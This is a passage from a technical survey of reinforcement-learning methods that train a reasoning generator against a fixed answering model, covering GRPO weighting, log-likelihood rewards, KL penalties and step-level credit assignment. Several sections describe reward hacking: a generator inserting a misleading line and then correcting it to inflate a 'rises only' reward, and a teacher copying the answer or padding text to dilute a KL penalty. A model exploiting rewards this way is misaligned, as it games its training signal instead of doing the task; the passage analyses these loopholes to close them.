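GRPO thus gives extra weight to hard questions, and just as much to questions the system almost always gets right. Tajwar and colleagues propose dividing by the group's mean reward instead, which gives a weight that approaches the value in the last column as the number of samples grows. With 16 samples, the weight at 2% is about 14 rather than 50, because most groups contain no success. They also prove that the gradient of the log success rate equals the average gradient over successful samples only. Fine-tuning on kept samples, with every question counting equally, therefore starts in the same direction as this policy gradient.

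When used to train two Qwen3 models on about 50,000 maths problems, the method matched or beat GRPO on all four main tests. In seven of eight comparisons it also raised the chance of finding at least one right answer in many attempts, whereas GRPO often lowered it. The models wrote their own answers, so these experiments don't test a fixed $F$, although the weighting formula doesn't depend on which model writes the answer.

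### Outcome reward against log-likelihood

The choice of reward can change whether training makes a sample more or less likely. If the reward in the pens example is the log-probability of £12, the average is −0.98 and the advantages become +0.87 for correct working, +0.06 for the right method with a slip (sample B), +0.93 for the bare answer and −1.33 for irrelevant text. Sample B's advantage was −0.10 under the outcome reward, so training now makes the slip more common instead of less.

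The two rewards compare B's success rate of 0.40 with different averages. The outcome reward uses the ordinary average of the success rates, 0.50, so B is below average. The other reward averages logarithms, which is equivalent to using the geometric average. That average is only 0.38, because the 0.10 for irrelevant text lowers a geometric average much more, so B is above it. The rewards disagree about B only until irrelevant text falls below about 22% of the samples (with the other three in the same proportions), when B becomes below average on both measures.

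The general rule is Jensen's inequality, by which the average of a logarithm is never larger than the logarithm of the average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim G}\big[\log F(y^*\mid x,z)\big]\;\le\;\log \mathbb{E}_{z\sim G}\big[F(y^*\mid x,z)\big].$$

In the pens example the left-hand side is −0.98 and the right-hand side is log 0.5025, or −0.69. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, build a training method called JEPO on this inequality. They want to maximise the right-hand side, the log-probability of the reference answer over all possible reasoning, but a finite number of samples gives a biased estimate of its gradient. The gradient of the left-hand side has a simple unbiased estimate, the policy gradient with $\log F$ as the reward. They show that the gap between the two sides, 0.29 here, equals the KL distance from the generator to the posterior, the distribution of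 reasoning given the right answer. The gap is zero only when all the reasoning that $G$ writes helps $F$ equally. Maximising the left-hand side therefore discourages variation in quality as well as low quality, and it penalises very bad samples the most.

JEPO can tighten the bound by drawing $n$ samples together and taking the logarithm of their average probability:

$$\mathbb{E}_{z_1,\dots,z_n\sim G}\left[\log\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}F(y^*\mid x,z_i)\right].$$

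In the pens example, one sample gives −0.98, two give −0.82, and the value approaches −0.69 as $n$ grows. With two samples, B's advantage is already negative again, because a good sample can make up for a bad one. But under the tighter objective the whole group shares one reward, so each sample's update picks up noise from the others.

Taking the log before or after averaging over samples gives two different objectives. Tajwar and colleagues take the log of the average success rate, which only changes how much each question counts. It never changes the order of samples within a question or the sign of B's advantage. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the gradient of this objective as the usual gradient divided by the success rate. Averaging the logs of individual samples instead can favour reasoning that temporarily lowers the success rate.

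### What the KL penalty does to the result

With log-likelihood as the reward, the best possible generator under a KL penalty has a simple form ($G_0$ is again the starting generator and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty):

$$G^*(z\mid x)\;\propto\;G_0(z\mid x)\,F(y^*\mid x,z)^{1/\beta}.$$

When $\beta$ is 1, this is the posterior, the distribution that one perfect round of filtering would produce. When $\beta$ is 0.1, it matches ten perfect rounds, because each round multiplies the probabilities by another factor of $F$. Tang and colleagues prove a related result for a trainable answering model. If the penalty applies to the reasoning and $\beta$ is 1, their objective is a lower bound on the log-probability of the answer when $G_0$ writes the reasoning.

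In the pens example, a $\beta$ of 0.1 leads to 78% correct working and 22% bare answers. Without a penalty, the best generator would write only bare answers, because $F$ responds slightly better to them. The penalty favours correct working because $G_0$ wrote it six times as often. This outweighs the difference in $F$'s responses until $\beta$ falls below about 0.03, when bare answers become the majority.

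Published values of $\beta$ vary widely. Viteri and colleagues set it to 0.1, while Tang and colleagues used 0.001, as did Kwiatkowski and colleagues on their maths problems. Training normally stops well short of the optimum, so a small $\beta$ doesn't guarantee a bad result. When Tang and colleagues varied $\beta$ from 0 to 0.1, larger values gave more improvement per unit of KL distance but less over the same number of steps.

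### Experiments with likelihood rewards

Kwiatkowski and colleagues compared outcome and log-probability rewards on two 3-billion-parameter models, with 32 samples per question. They measured success both with greedy decoding, which always chooses the most probable next token, and with random sampling. Perplexity is measured on the reference answer, so lower is better.

| Model and problems | Greedy: outcome | Greedy: log-prob. | Sampled: outcome | Sampled: log-prob. | Perplexity: outcome | Perplexity: log-prob. |
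|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, MATH | 42.7% | 43.3% | 41.4% | 34.7% | 13.9 | 2.2 |
| Qwen, MATH | 55.9% | 56.8% | 55.4% | 44.2% | 8.3 | 1.6 |
| Llama, DeepScaleR | 28.6% | 32.4% | 28.5% | 18.0% | 16.9 | 2.3 |
| Qwen, DeepScaleR | 38.3% | 37.9% | 38.6% | 25.8% | 34.9 | 1.8 |

With greedy decoding, the log-probability and outcome rewards perform about equally, except in one case where log-probability is clearly better. With sampling, log-probability does worse every time, by 7 to 13 percentage points. The logarithm seems to be responsible, because training with raw probability as the reward gave sampled results within about two points of those from the outcome reward.

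Kwiatkowski and colleagues explain that an outcome reward barely changes when the probability of the right answer drops from 0.01 to zero, while a log-probability reward changes sharply. A model trained on log-probability therefore keeps some probability on every plausible answer, which gives good perplexity but makes random sampling pick wrong answers more often. Much of this effect presumably comes from the answering half of the model, which training couldn't change if $F$ were fixed. In that case, sampling might reduce accuracy less, and perplexity might also improve less.

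Tang and colleagues trained Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion weights on MATH. The outcome reward did best on the training questions, as expected, because training with it maximises those scores. On new questions, the multi-sample version of JEPO performed about as well, and at 70 billion weights it did slightly better, reaching about 70%. The multi-sample version also beat the single-sample version on the training questions. Kwiatkowski and colleagues found no strong difference between JEPO and the plain log-probability reward under greedy decoding, and judged JEPO's extra complexity unjustified. They suspect that log-probability did less well in an earlier result from Tang's group because the group sampled answers at random.

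The two groups also report different results for long answers such as proofs. Kwiatkowski's models, whose reasoning shrank to about ten tokens, only matched supervised fine-tuning. At the start of training, longer reasoning was associated with a lower log-probability for the right answer, so the policy gradient immediately favoured short reasoning. A stronger KL penalty or a penalty for short reasoning kept the reasoning long but made the results worse. Tang and colleagues report that JEPO eventually beat supervised fine-tuning on proofs. They trained for about ten times as long, with larger batches and a lower learning rate, so the reasoning may need much more training before it helps.

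### RLP: rewarding better predictions

Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, use a likelihood reward on ordinary text, which has no questions or reference answers. The model reads the start of a document, writes a short thought and then predicts the next token. The reward for a thought $z$ is

$$r(z)=\log p_\theta(\text{next token}\mid\text{context},z)-\log \bar p(\text{next token}\mid\text{context})$$

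where $\bar p$ is a slowly updated copy of the model that predicts the token without a thought. A positive reward means that the thought made the real next token more probable than the copy did. On average, the reward equals the reduction in prediction error, measured as cross-entropy.

Hatamizadeh and colleagues let the copy lag behind the model partly to discourage reward hacking. But the second term is the same for every thought about the same context, so it cancels when the trainer subtracts the group average. The term makes the reward easier to interpret but doesn't affect which thoughts training favours. The same is true of any fixed "no reasoning" score that a trainer subtracts before comparing samples within a group.

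RLP treats the reward as a constant and differentiates only the probabilities of the thought's tokens. Its update therefore has the same form as the one for a fixed $F$, but the thought generator and the predictor share weights, so the update also changes the predictor.

RLP raised a 1.7-billion-weight Qwen3 model's average score on a set of maths and science tests from 30.3% to 36.0%, while further ordinary pretraining on the same tokens raised it only to 30.9%. Nearly all of RLP's advantage was in science (39.7% against 32.0%); in maths it was one point. After identical further training, the lead shrank to 2.6 points overall. A 12-billion-weight model improved much more, from 42.8% to 61.3%, although its score on one set of competition problems fell from 70.6% to 57.2%.

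### When the answering model learns too

If the same weights write the reasoning and score the answer, the reward itself depends on $\theta$. The product rule then adds the second gradient term, which is absent when $F$ is fixed:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[R_\theta]=\mathbb{E}\big[R_\theta\,\nabla_\theta\log G_\theta(z\mid x)+\nabla_\theta R_\theta\big].$$

With a log-likelihood reward, $\nabla_\theta R_\theta$ is the gradient used in ordinary supervised training on the reference answer. For sample B in the pens example, the first term changes how often the model writes the slip, and the second raises the 0.40 probability of answering £12 after the slip.

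*Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling* (Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues, 2024), the current version of their paper on Markovian agents, measures the effect of removing the second gradient term while keeping the question hidden from the answering half. For each training question, Llama 3.1 8B writes several pieces of reasoning in parallel, with a limit of 50 to 150 tokens depending on the task. The reward is the log-probability of the right answer given this reasoning, minus its log-probability given reasoning written by the untrained model. Training standardises the rewards within the group, as GRPO does, and combines both gradient terms with a KL penalty.

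| Test | Untrained | Expert iteration | First term only | Both terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 19.6% | 61.6% | 62.2% | 57.1% |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 36.1% | 65.6% | 79.3% | 79.9% |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 21.4% | 53.2% | 46.6% | 55.5% |
| SVAMP (short maths problems) | 18.0% | 38.7% | 40.7% | 42.3% |
| Adding fifteen numbers | 1.0% | 76.0% | 81.0% | 98.0% |
| Mean | 19.2% | 59.0% | 62.0% | 66.6% |

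The second term adds 4.6 points on average with the additions, but only 1.5 without them. On GSM8K the full method is the worst of the three, 5.1 points behind the version without the second term. The confidence intervals for those two scores barely overlap, so the choice of test questions probably doesn't explain the gap. Differences between training runs still might, because the intervals are no wider than the number of test questions would make them and so don't seem to account for those differences.

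None of these versions has a fixed $F$. The version with only the first term comes closest, but its two halves share weights, so each update to the reasoning also affects how the model answers. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about the fixed design, but they suggest that most of the improvement doesn't depend on training the answers directly.

"Expert iteration" here also differs from the usual filter, because it applies the policy-gradient loss only to samples whose reward is more than one standard deviation above the average of past rewards. That threshold is the same for all questions, so samples from easy questions will tend to pass it more often. Expert iteration scored 3 points lower than the first-term-only version, mostly because of ARC-Challenge, but 6.6 points higher on MMLU. The 3-point gap is therefore weak evidence that policy gradients are better than selection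 in general.

Tsilivis and colleagues found a more specific weakness of selection when they trained small transformers to tell whether a list of 50 bits contained an odd or even number of −1s. After ordinary pretraining, the models were still guessing. Reinforce, GRPO and STaR (the filtering method of Zelikman and colleagues) all raised accuracy to 100% within a few rounds, except that STaR became unstable when the reward checked only the final answer and the sampling temperature was high, which makes the text more random. Tsilivis and colleagues attribute the instability to the lack of negative rewards combined with the scarcity of positive ones.

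In the experiments of Viteri and colleagues, the choice of baseline mattered much more than the second gradient term. In one variant, they replaced the comparison within a group with a running average of past rewards. This variant reached 97.5% on the addition problems, but on GSM8K and SVAMP training collapsed and accuracy fell to zero. A running average mixes easy and hard questions, so a sample can look good or bad merely because its question was easy or hard.

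## Which parts of the reasoning deserve the credit?

A high reward doesn't mean that all of the reasoning was good, or even that any of it was. $F$ may have reached the right answer by luck or without needing the reasoning, or one useful step may have made up for several useless ones. These problems need different remedies.

### Luck in the output model's answer

After correct working in the pens example, $F$ answers £12 nine times in ten. The tenth time, the outcome reward is 0 and training makes the correct working less probable. Write $p(z)$ for $F$'s chance of answering correctly after reading reasoning $z$. The variance of a 0-or-1 reward then splits into two parts:

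$$\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(R)}_{0.250}=\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_z\big(p(z)\big)}_{0.102}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_z\big[p(z)(1-p(z))\big]}_{0.148}$$

Of the variation in the reward, 0.102 comes from differences between the samples and 0.148 comes from $F$'s own randomness, which would remain even if $G$ wrote the same text every time. So 59% of the variation is noise that doesn't reflect differences in the reasoning. Sample B, which uses the right method but makes a slip, produces about two-thirds of that noise, because $G$ writes it most often and its 40% chance of success is close to 50%, where the randomness is greatest.

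If $F$ answers four times per sample and the trainer averages the results, the noise falls to a quarter of its previous value, or 0.037, and makes up 27% of the remaining variation. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Tree-Style Branching Matters for Thought Advantage Estimation in GRPO*, studied this kind of averaging in a single model that writes a thought and then an answer. They show that with one answer per thought, the noise in each thought's advantage never falls below a fixed floor, however many thoughts the model writes. With $M$ answers per thought, the noise shrinks roughly as $1/M$. On maths problems, the reward variance within a thought was 38.5% of the largest value possible for a 0-or-1 reward, compared with 59% in the pens example. Their maths "answer" included some of the working, so not all of this variance came from the final line.

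They then trained a 3-billion-weight Qwen model in three ways:

| Thoughts × answers per thought | GSM8K | Seconds per training step |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 1 | 62.5% | 111 |
| 16 × 1 | 65.1% | 225 |
| 4 × 4 | 70.6% | 133 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that accurate advantages may require several answers per thought. This holds for the advantage of any one thought, but the update averages over all thoughts. For a fixed number of calls to $F$ in the pens example, sampling new reasoning therefore reduces the noise more than sampling extra answers. Extra answers added little computation in these experiments because generating the thoughts took most of it. The accuracy gain also nearly disappeared on a second model, Qwen3-4B, which scored 17.5%, 17.9% and 18.1% in the three setups.

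A likelihood reward removes the 0.148. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025) proves that the resulting policy gradient never has more variance than one based on sampled answers. The proof uses the same split as above. The variance of the sampled version equals that of the likelihood version plus an average of variances, which can't be negative. The proof again assumes that only an exact match counts as correct. If $F$ often writes "12 pounds", the probability of "£12" understates how much the reasoning helped.

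Making $F$ always output its most probable answer would also remove the randomness, but it would change what the reward measures. Reasoning that led $F$ to assign £12 a probability of 55% would then get the same reward as reasoning that led it to assign 95%.

### What the output model could do unaided

$F$ has a 0.20 chance of answering £12 from the question alone. Correct working therefore adds 0.70, the right method with a slip adds 0.20, the bare answer adds 0.75, and irrelevant text subtracts 0.10. Because $F$ is fixed, the 0.20 never changes, so the trainer can measure it once per question before training starts.

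Subtracting the 0.20 from every reward only adds another baseline, which leaves the expected gradient unchanged. So training with an outcome reward still makes sample B rarer, even though B doubles $F$'s unaided chance, because B is worse than what $G$ usually writes.

The comparison does matter for filtering. If the trainer keeps a success only when the reasoning raises $F$'s chance above 0.20, the irrelevant text disappears from the training set, and $F$'s success rate after one round is 0.74 instead of 0.71. The effect is larger on easy questions. Suppose $F$ alone is right 95% of the time and every piece of reasoning lowers that to 90%. The ordinary filter still keeps 90% of the samples, even though all of them make $F$ less likely to be right.

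It can also help a trainer decide how much each question should count. In the pens example, $G$'s reasoning raises the success rate by 0.30 on average. If it raised another question's rate from 0.95 to 0.97, weighting questions by average gain would give the pens problem 15 times as much influence. Such weights change the training objective, so they are a choice about where reasoning should improve, not a way to reduce noise.

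*From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment in language models, describes the general idea as a difference reward, which compares what happened with what would have happened under some default. The credit depends on the default. Correct working gets a credit of 0.70 when the default is no reasoning, 0.80 when it is irrelevant text and 0.40 when it is the generator's average sample.

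### Sound reasoning that the output model can't use

The opposite error is to punish good reasoning. Suppose $G$ sometimes works out the price of one pen, two-thirds of a pound, and multiplies it by 18. The method is valid, but $F$ handles fractions badly and reaches £12 only 15% of the time after reading it. This reasoning scores below the group average and below no reasoning at all, so training removes it. Averaging more answers doesn't help, because the low score accurately measures how useful the text is to this $F$. The same reasoning might have scored well with a stronger output model.

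One alternative is to have a separate model judge the reasoning directly. Shen, Tu and Wang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-based Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge*, show a judge the full reasoning and restrict it to the answers "Yes" and "No". The reward is

$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{\log p(\text{Yes})-\log p(\text{No})}{\tau}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1 and $\tau$ controls how sharply the reward reacts. With $\tau$ at 1, a judge that gives "Yes" a probability of 0.6 and "No" 0.2 produces a reward of 0.75. Scores below a threshold become zero. The judge needs only one step of computation per sample and no reference answer, so the method works on unlabelled questions.

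Before any training, Shen and colleagues compared the judges' scores with a check of the final answer, on a scale where the check itself scores 100. A Qwen3-8B judge scored 88.0 on GSM8K and 93.0 on SVAMP, while a Llama 3.1 8B judge scored 82.0 and 87.5. The judges can therefore often tell whether the answer is right. But the scores are weak evidence of whether a judge would accept valid working that $F$ can't use, or reject flawed working that ends in the right number. A judge would lose marks for rejecting such flawed working, because the comparison uses only the final answer.

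In training, a strong judge alone did about as well as rewards based on correct answers, and better as the amount of unlabelled data grew. Combining the two worked best, beating answer-based rewards alone by 5 to 10 points on models with fewer than a billion weights, but by only about 1.5 points on a 6.7-billion-weight model. Shen and colleagues report that the answer-based rewards kept training with the judge stable. A system with a separate $F$ could use the same mixture, using the judge to check for what $F$'s score misses.

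### One score for many steps

Sample B contains a correct method, dividing 18 by three, and an arithmetic error, giving the result as five. Its advantage under the outcome reward is −0.10. A plain policy gradient applies that advantage to every token, so one update makes both the correct method and the error less probable.

Averaging over many samples partly corrects this. If correct working opens with the same line, that line gains 0.119 from sample A and loses 0.041 from sample B, while the slip only loses. A single score is therefore right on average but noisy, and the noise grows with the length of the reasoning. Zhang notes that uniform credit works reasonably well for short reasoning, such as a school maths solution of roughly 500 tokens. DeepSeek-R1 averages about 23,000 tokens per problem on a 2025 mathematics competition, and a decisive line gets the same credit as every other line.

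To separate the steps, a trainer can stop the reasoning partway, let $G$ finish it several times and average the rewards. The average is the value of that point, and a step's credit is the change in value that it causes. For sample B, this gives:

| Point in the reasoning | Average success if $G$ continues from here | Credit for the step |
|---|---|---|
| Before $G$ writes anything | 0.50 | |
| After "divide 18 by three" | 0.61 | +0.11 |
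| After "that makes five" | 0.40 | −0.21 |

The 0.61 is the average success of samples A and B, weighted by how often $G$ writes each. The credits add up to the sample's advantage of −0.10, but now the method gets a positive update and the slip gets a larger negative one.

In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) brought this approach to language-model reasoning. PPO (proximal policy optimisation), the standard algorithm at the time, uses a critic to predict the value of each point. They replaced these predictions with the average result of nine continuations. They also measured values more precisely, with 256 continuations per point, and found that most steps barely changed the chance of success. For most of training, PPO's critic did little better than chance at picking the best of five possible next steps, even though it looked well trained by the usual statistic. Its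 errors also grew towards the end of the reasoning, where the text was less like its training data.

The continuations made each round of training up to twice as slow for a 7-billion-weight model and up to five times as slow for a 1.1-billion-weight one. But the models learned more from each round, so Kazemnejad and colleagues still matched PPO's best accuracy sooner overall, 1.5 times as fast with the larger model and 3 times as fast with the smaller.

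With a separate output model, every continuation also needs an answer from $F$. Sampling nine continuations before each of five steps would add 45 calls to $F$ per sample. That would raise the total in Asawa and colleagues' example of a small training run from 32,000 calls to about 1.5 million.

Assigning credit to smaller parts of the reasoning is not always worth this effort. Wang and colleagues compared three methods on predicting a path of movement from an image. Ordinary GRPO had an error of 188. TreeRPO, which branches into different continuations at points in the text at most 64 tokens apart, reduced it to 157. Averaging four answers after each complete thought did slightly better, at 151.

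### Learned scorers and deleted steps

A learned step scorer can rate new reasoning without sampling more continuations. Math-Shepherd, as Zhang describes it, samples continuations from each step, labels the step correct if enough of them reach the right answer, and trains the scorer on these labels. But the labels depend on the model that wrote the continuations, and also on $F$ when $F$ is a separate model, so the scorer can become outdated as $G$ changes.

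Adding up a scorer's ratings for each step rewards padding. If every harmless step earns 0.9, ten of them add 9 to the total, which can outweigh the low rating of a step that ruins the solution. PURE, a 2025 method in Zhang's survey, values reasoning by its lowest-rated remaining step instead of the sum, so extra harmless steps can't compensate for an error.

Another option is to delete a step and measure how much the chance of a right answer falls. Zhang describes SPRO as a method that does this and reports that it made training 3.4 times as efficient as GRPO. For a fixed $F$, deletion takes fairly little compute, because $G$ doesn't have to write anything new. But it fails when steps repeat each other. Suppose the working states the total twice, and $F$ succeeds 90% of the time if the working includes at least one of the statements and 20% of the time if it includes neither. Deleting just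 one doesn't change the success rate, so each statement gets zero credit, even though together they raise the rate by 70 percentage points.

Shapley values, a method from game theory, solve this by averaging each step's contribution over every order in which the steps could be added. Each statement would receive 0.35. The exact calculation requires a score for every subset of the steps, or 1,024 versions of a ten-step chain. SCAR, another method from 2025, therefore estimates the values from a sample of these versions. Many of them would be disjointed text unlike $F$'s usual input.

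### Changes in the probability of the answer

If $F$'s probabilities are available, the trainer can check the reference answer after every step. Let $\ell_k$ be the log-probability that $F$ gives to $y^*$ after the first $k$ steps, with $\ell_0$ the value before any reasoning. A step's gain is $\ell_k-\ell_{k-1}$, and in the sum over all $K$ steps the intermediate terms cancel:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}(\ell_k-\ell_{k-1})=\ell_K-\ell_0.$$

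For correct working in the pens example, the total is log(0.90/0.20), or 1.50, however the generator divides the reasoning into steps.

A trainer might decide to reward the rises and ignore the falls, so that a wrong turn isn't punished if the reasoning recovers. This opens a loophole. Suppose $G$ inserts a misleading line and then corrects it:

| Step | $F$'s chance of £12 | Change in log-probability | Reward for rises only | Reward for new highs only |
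|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.20 | | | |
| Sets out the method | 0.40 | +0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Misleading line | 0.05 | −2.08 | 0 | 0 |
| Correction and six lots | 0.80 | +2.77 | 2.77 | 0.69 |
| States the total | 0.90 | +0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Total | | 1.50 | 3.58 | 1.50 |

Without the misleading line, rewarding rises would also give 1.50. The detour adds 2.08 to the reward, exactly the size of the fall, even though $F$ ends up no more likely to answer correctly. The generator could repeat the detour to increase its reward further.

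Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Intrinsic Rewards for Reasoning in Large Language Models*, close this loophole by rewarding a step only if it takes the log-probability above every earlier value:

$$g_k=\max\Big(0,\ \ell_k-\max_{j<k}\ell_j\Big).$$

If a step is rewarded only for raising the value to a new high, the rewards add up to the best value reached minus the starting value, so a fall followed by a recovery adds nothing to the total. On 84 GSM8K problems, several ways of adding up the steps were compared with the success rate measured from continuations. The rank correlation with that rate was 0.67 when only new highs counted and 0.41 when every rise counted.

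Under their rule, reasoning that reaches a high value and then goes wrong keeps its reward. If $F$'s chance of £12 went from 0.20 to 0.90 and then down to 0.10, the total would still be 1.50. A separate reward for the correct final answer covers this case, and they weight it 100 times as heavily in training. They also fine-tune the model on its own correct solutions, with a small weight.

The model in these experiments scores its own reasoning, so the same partial reasoning can get a different score later in training. This would not happen with a fixed output model $F$.

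Trained on eight separate tasks with 3-billion-weight models, the full method beat GRPO on all of them, by between 2.2 points on GSM8K and 11 points on two sets of science questions. The gains were smaller when the models trained on broad data and then took other tests. The text results for 3-billion-weight models, averaged over four tests, were:

| Reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 60.1% |
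| Answer likelihood after the full reasoning | 60.5% |
| New highs only, without a correctness reward | 63.0% |
| Correct final answer | 63.9% |
| Correct answer plus new highs, credited step by step | 64.4% |
| Correct answer plus new highs, one total for all steps | 64.9% |
| As above, plus fine-tuning on correct solutions | 65.1% |

At 7 billion weights, the full method reached 73.5%, compared with 70.8% for the correctness reward alone. Every figure comes from a single training run, so differences of a point or less could easily be due to chance.

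The table gives little evidence that the gains come from crediting individual steps. In the default version, Wang and colleagues add up the step rewards and apply the total equally to all the reasoning tokens, so a useful step gets no more credit than a useless one. The version that did credit steps individually scored half a point lower. The experiments do support the claim that adding a reward for the best point in the reasoning can improve on a correctness reward alone. Checking the answer after every step lengthened training by only 7%.

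A similar question is which parts of a long reference answer to score. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* describes Direct Reasoning Optimization, which gives more weight to the reference-answer tokens whose probability varies most from one piece of reasoning to another. Tokens that $F$ would predict equally well after any reasoning therefore count less.

### Can the output model judge unfinished reasoning?

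All of this assumes that $F$'s probability after half a solution is a fair measure of that half-solution, which may be false because $F$ normally receives complete reasoning. Suppose the working begins "18 divided by 3 is 6". At that point $F$ might well output 6 as the answer, and the probability it assigns to £12 could drop from 0.20 to 0.05. Multiplying by £2 then raises that probability to 0.90. The first step, though necessary, gets a reward of −1.39, and the second gets +2.89. Rewarding only new highs in the probability removes the penalty on the first step but still gives all the credit to the second.

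Continuations handle this case better because they measure where the reasoning leads, rather than what $F$ would answer if the reasoning stopped there. Wang and colleagues compared the two measures at 225 intermediate points in the GSM8K solutions, with 32 continuations from each point. The rank correlation was 0.62, compared with 0.25 from assuming that later points are better. So the probability after each step is informative, at least on short problems and when the same model judges the partial reasoning and finishes it. It might be less informative when $F$ is a separate model. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that an invalid step can earn credit if it makes the reference answer more probable.

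A trainer can limit the damage by crediting each step with the whole gain from that point to the end, $\ell_K-\ell_{k-1}$, instead of its immediate effect. The division then gets +1.50 and the multiplication +2.89. The term $\ell_{k-1}$ depends only on text written before the step, so it works as a baseline. A poor estimate from $F$ there makes the update noisier without changing its average direction. But an early step again shares the credit or blame for everything after it.

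## What has been built this way, and how well did it work?

Only a few systems keep a separate output model fixed while the generator trains, but the idea is older than today's reasoning models. Rainier (2022) wrote statements of background knowledge for a question-answering model. Directional Stimulus Prompting (2023) trained a small model to write a hint for each input to a closed model. *Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation* (2026) describes the small model's training as supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. Asawa and colleagues point out that the supervised fine-tuning needed expert labels and that the hints had to follow a set format, such as a list of keywords for a summary.

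In 2024, Lee and colleagues built LM-Guided Chain-of-Thought, in which a model with fewer than a billion weights wrote rationales for a frozen model with more than ten billion. They tested it on HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, two sets of questions whose answers require facts from several documents.

### Plans for the next chapter of a novel

Gurung and Lapata's story system closely follows the fixed-$F$ design. The generator receives a sketch of the whole story, a summary of the plot so far, notes on the three main characters, the previous chapter and a short synopsis of the next one. It reasons about this material, then writes a detailed plan. The story writer, a frozen copy of the same 7-billion-weight Qwen 2.5 model, writes the chapter from the background and the plan. GRPO updates the generator using the perplexity-improvement reward.

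The training set was about 1,000 chapters from 22 recent books, and the test chapters came from four others. For each comparison, people with jobs in creative writing judged 20 pairs of results, with one judgement per pair. The table gives the estimated chance that a judge prefers the first option.

| Quality | Trained plan over no plan | Trained plan over untrained plan | Untrained plan over no plan |
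|---|---|---|---|
| Plot | 52.9% | 62.5% | 72.2% |
| Characters | 46.7% | 61.5% | 68.8% |
| Creativity | 81.2% | 70.6% | 57.1% |
| Development | 52.9% | 66.7% | 68.8% |
| Language | 80.0% | 58.8% | 66.7% |
| Overall | 76.5% | 64.7% | 66.7% |

The middle column measures the effect of training, but the evidence is weak. The overall preference of 64.7% matches 11 wins out of 17, with three ties left out, and chance alone would give at least that many wins about one time in six. The 76.5% preference over no plan is stronger evidence, since chance would give at least 76.5% only about one time in 40. On plot, trained plans beat untrained ones and untrained ones clearly beat no plan, yet trained plans barely beat no plan. With so few judgements, this inconsistency is probably noise.

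The reward rose on new books. For science fiction, the average improvement in perplexity went from 0.68% with untrained plans to 1.68% with trained ones, and for historical fiction from −0.33% to 0.60%. These changes are small, but the improvement was somewhat related to quality, as its rank correlation with the judges' preferences was 0.33 over 60 comparisons.

Gurung and Lapata also fine-tuned the story writer directly on the real chapters, but judges preferred chapters written from the trained plans 90% of the time. The fine-tuned writer repeated itself badly, which Gurung and Lapata suspect was due to overfitting to the small collection of books. In early tests, judges almost always preferred the real chapter to anything the models wrote.

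With 3-billion-weight models the benefit was smaller, and judges preferred the untrained planner's plans for creativity and language. Gurung and Lapata suggest that larger models learn useful reasoning more easily. But both the planner and the story writer were smaller, so the weaker result could equally be due to the story writer making poorer use of the plans. *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025) later used the same task and reward.

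### Teachers that read the answer first

A generator usually has to find the answer before training can reward it. Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, remove this requirement by putting the worked solution in the generator's prompt. The generator, called the teacher, only has to write an explanation that leads from the question to the solution, so it can be trained on problems it could never solve on its own. A second model, the student, reads the question and the explanation, and the teacher's reward depends on the log-probability that the student gives to the solution. Both models have 7 billion weights, and the student's weights stay fixed throughout this stage.

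A teacher with the solution in its prompt could simply copy it into the explanation. To discourage this, the reward has a second term:

$$R=\operatorname{avg}_k\,\log F(y^*_k\mid x,z,y^*_{<k})\;-\;\lambda\,\operatorname{avg}_t\,\mathrm{KL}\big(G_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y^*,z_{<t})\,\|\,F(\cdot\mid x,z_{<t})\big)$$

Here $k$ indexes the solution's tokens, $t$ indexes the explanation's tokens, and $\lambda$ is 3. The second term is a penalty that compares the teacher's and student's predictions of the next token at each point in the explanation. The teacher has the solution in its input, while the student has only the question and the explanation so far. The penalty is small if the student would have continued in much the same way, and large if the teacher's choice makes sense only to a reader who already has the solution. Cetin and colleagues also apply the usual, separate penalty for drifting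 away from the starting generator.

Take the pens problem again, with invented numbers. Suppose the teacher opens with "£12" 90% of the time and with working 10% of the time, while the student, seeing only the question, would give these openings 5% and 95%. The KL distance at that token is

0.90 × ln(0.90/0.05) + 0.10 × ln(0.10/0.95) = 2.38.

If the explanation is only "£12", the penalty is three times this, or 7.1. Raising the student's chance of the right answer from 0.90 to 0.95 adds only 0.05 in log-probability, so the penalty for copying the answer far outweighs the gain.

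However, the teacher can dilute an averaged penalty by writing more predictable text. If it writes "£12" and follows it with 500 tokens of ordinary working that the student predicts perfectly, the average penalty drops to 0.014, and stating the answer first increases the total reward again. Cetin and colleagues therefore add a penalty for the largest KL distance at any single token, with a weight of 0.01. In this example it subtracts another 0.07 however long the explanation is, which is more than the gain of 0.05. They add the student's lowest log-probability for any solution token in the same way, so that one badly explained step lowers the reward even when the average is good.

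The penalty doesn't forbid the answer. By the end of good working the student expects "£12" too, so writing it there costs almost nothing.

Cetin and colleagues tested the teachers by fine-tuning new students on their explanations, so the final scores don't come from a fixed output model. Each score below is an average over a maths competition (AIME 2024), a broader set of maths problems and a set of graduate-level science questions.

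| Source of the explanations | 7B student, 1,000 examples | 7B student, 17,000 examples | 32B student, 1,000 examples | 32B student, 17,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 39.2 | 39.2 | 53.2 | 53.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1, edited | 42.4 | 46.6 | 65.6 | 71.5 |
| Trained 7B teacher | 47.4 | 49.5 | 71.4 | 73.2 |

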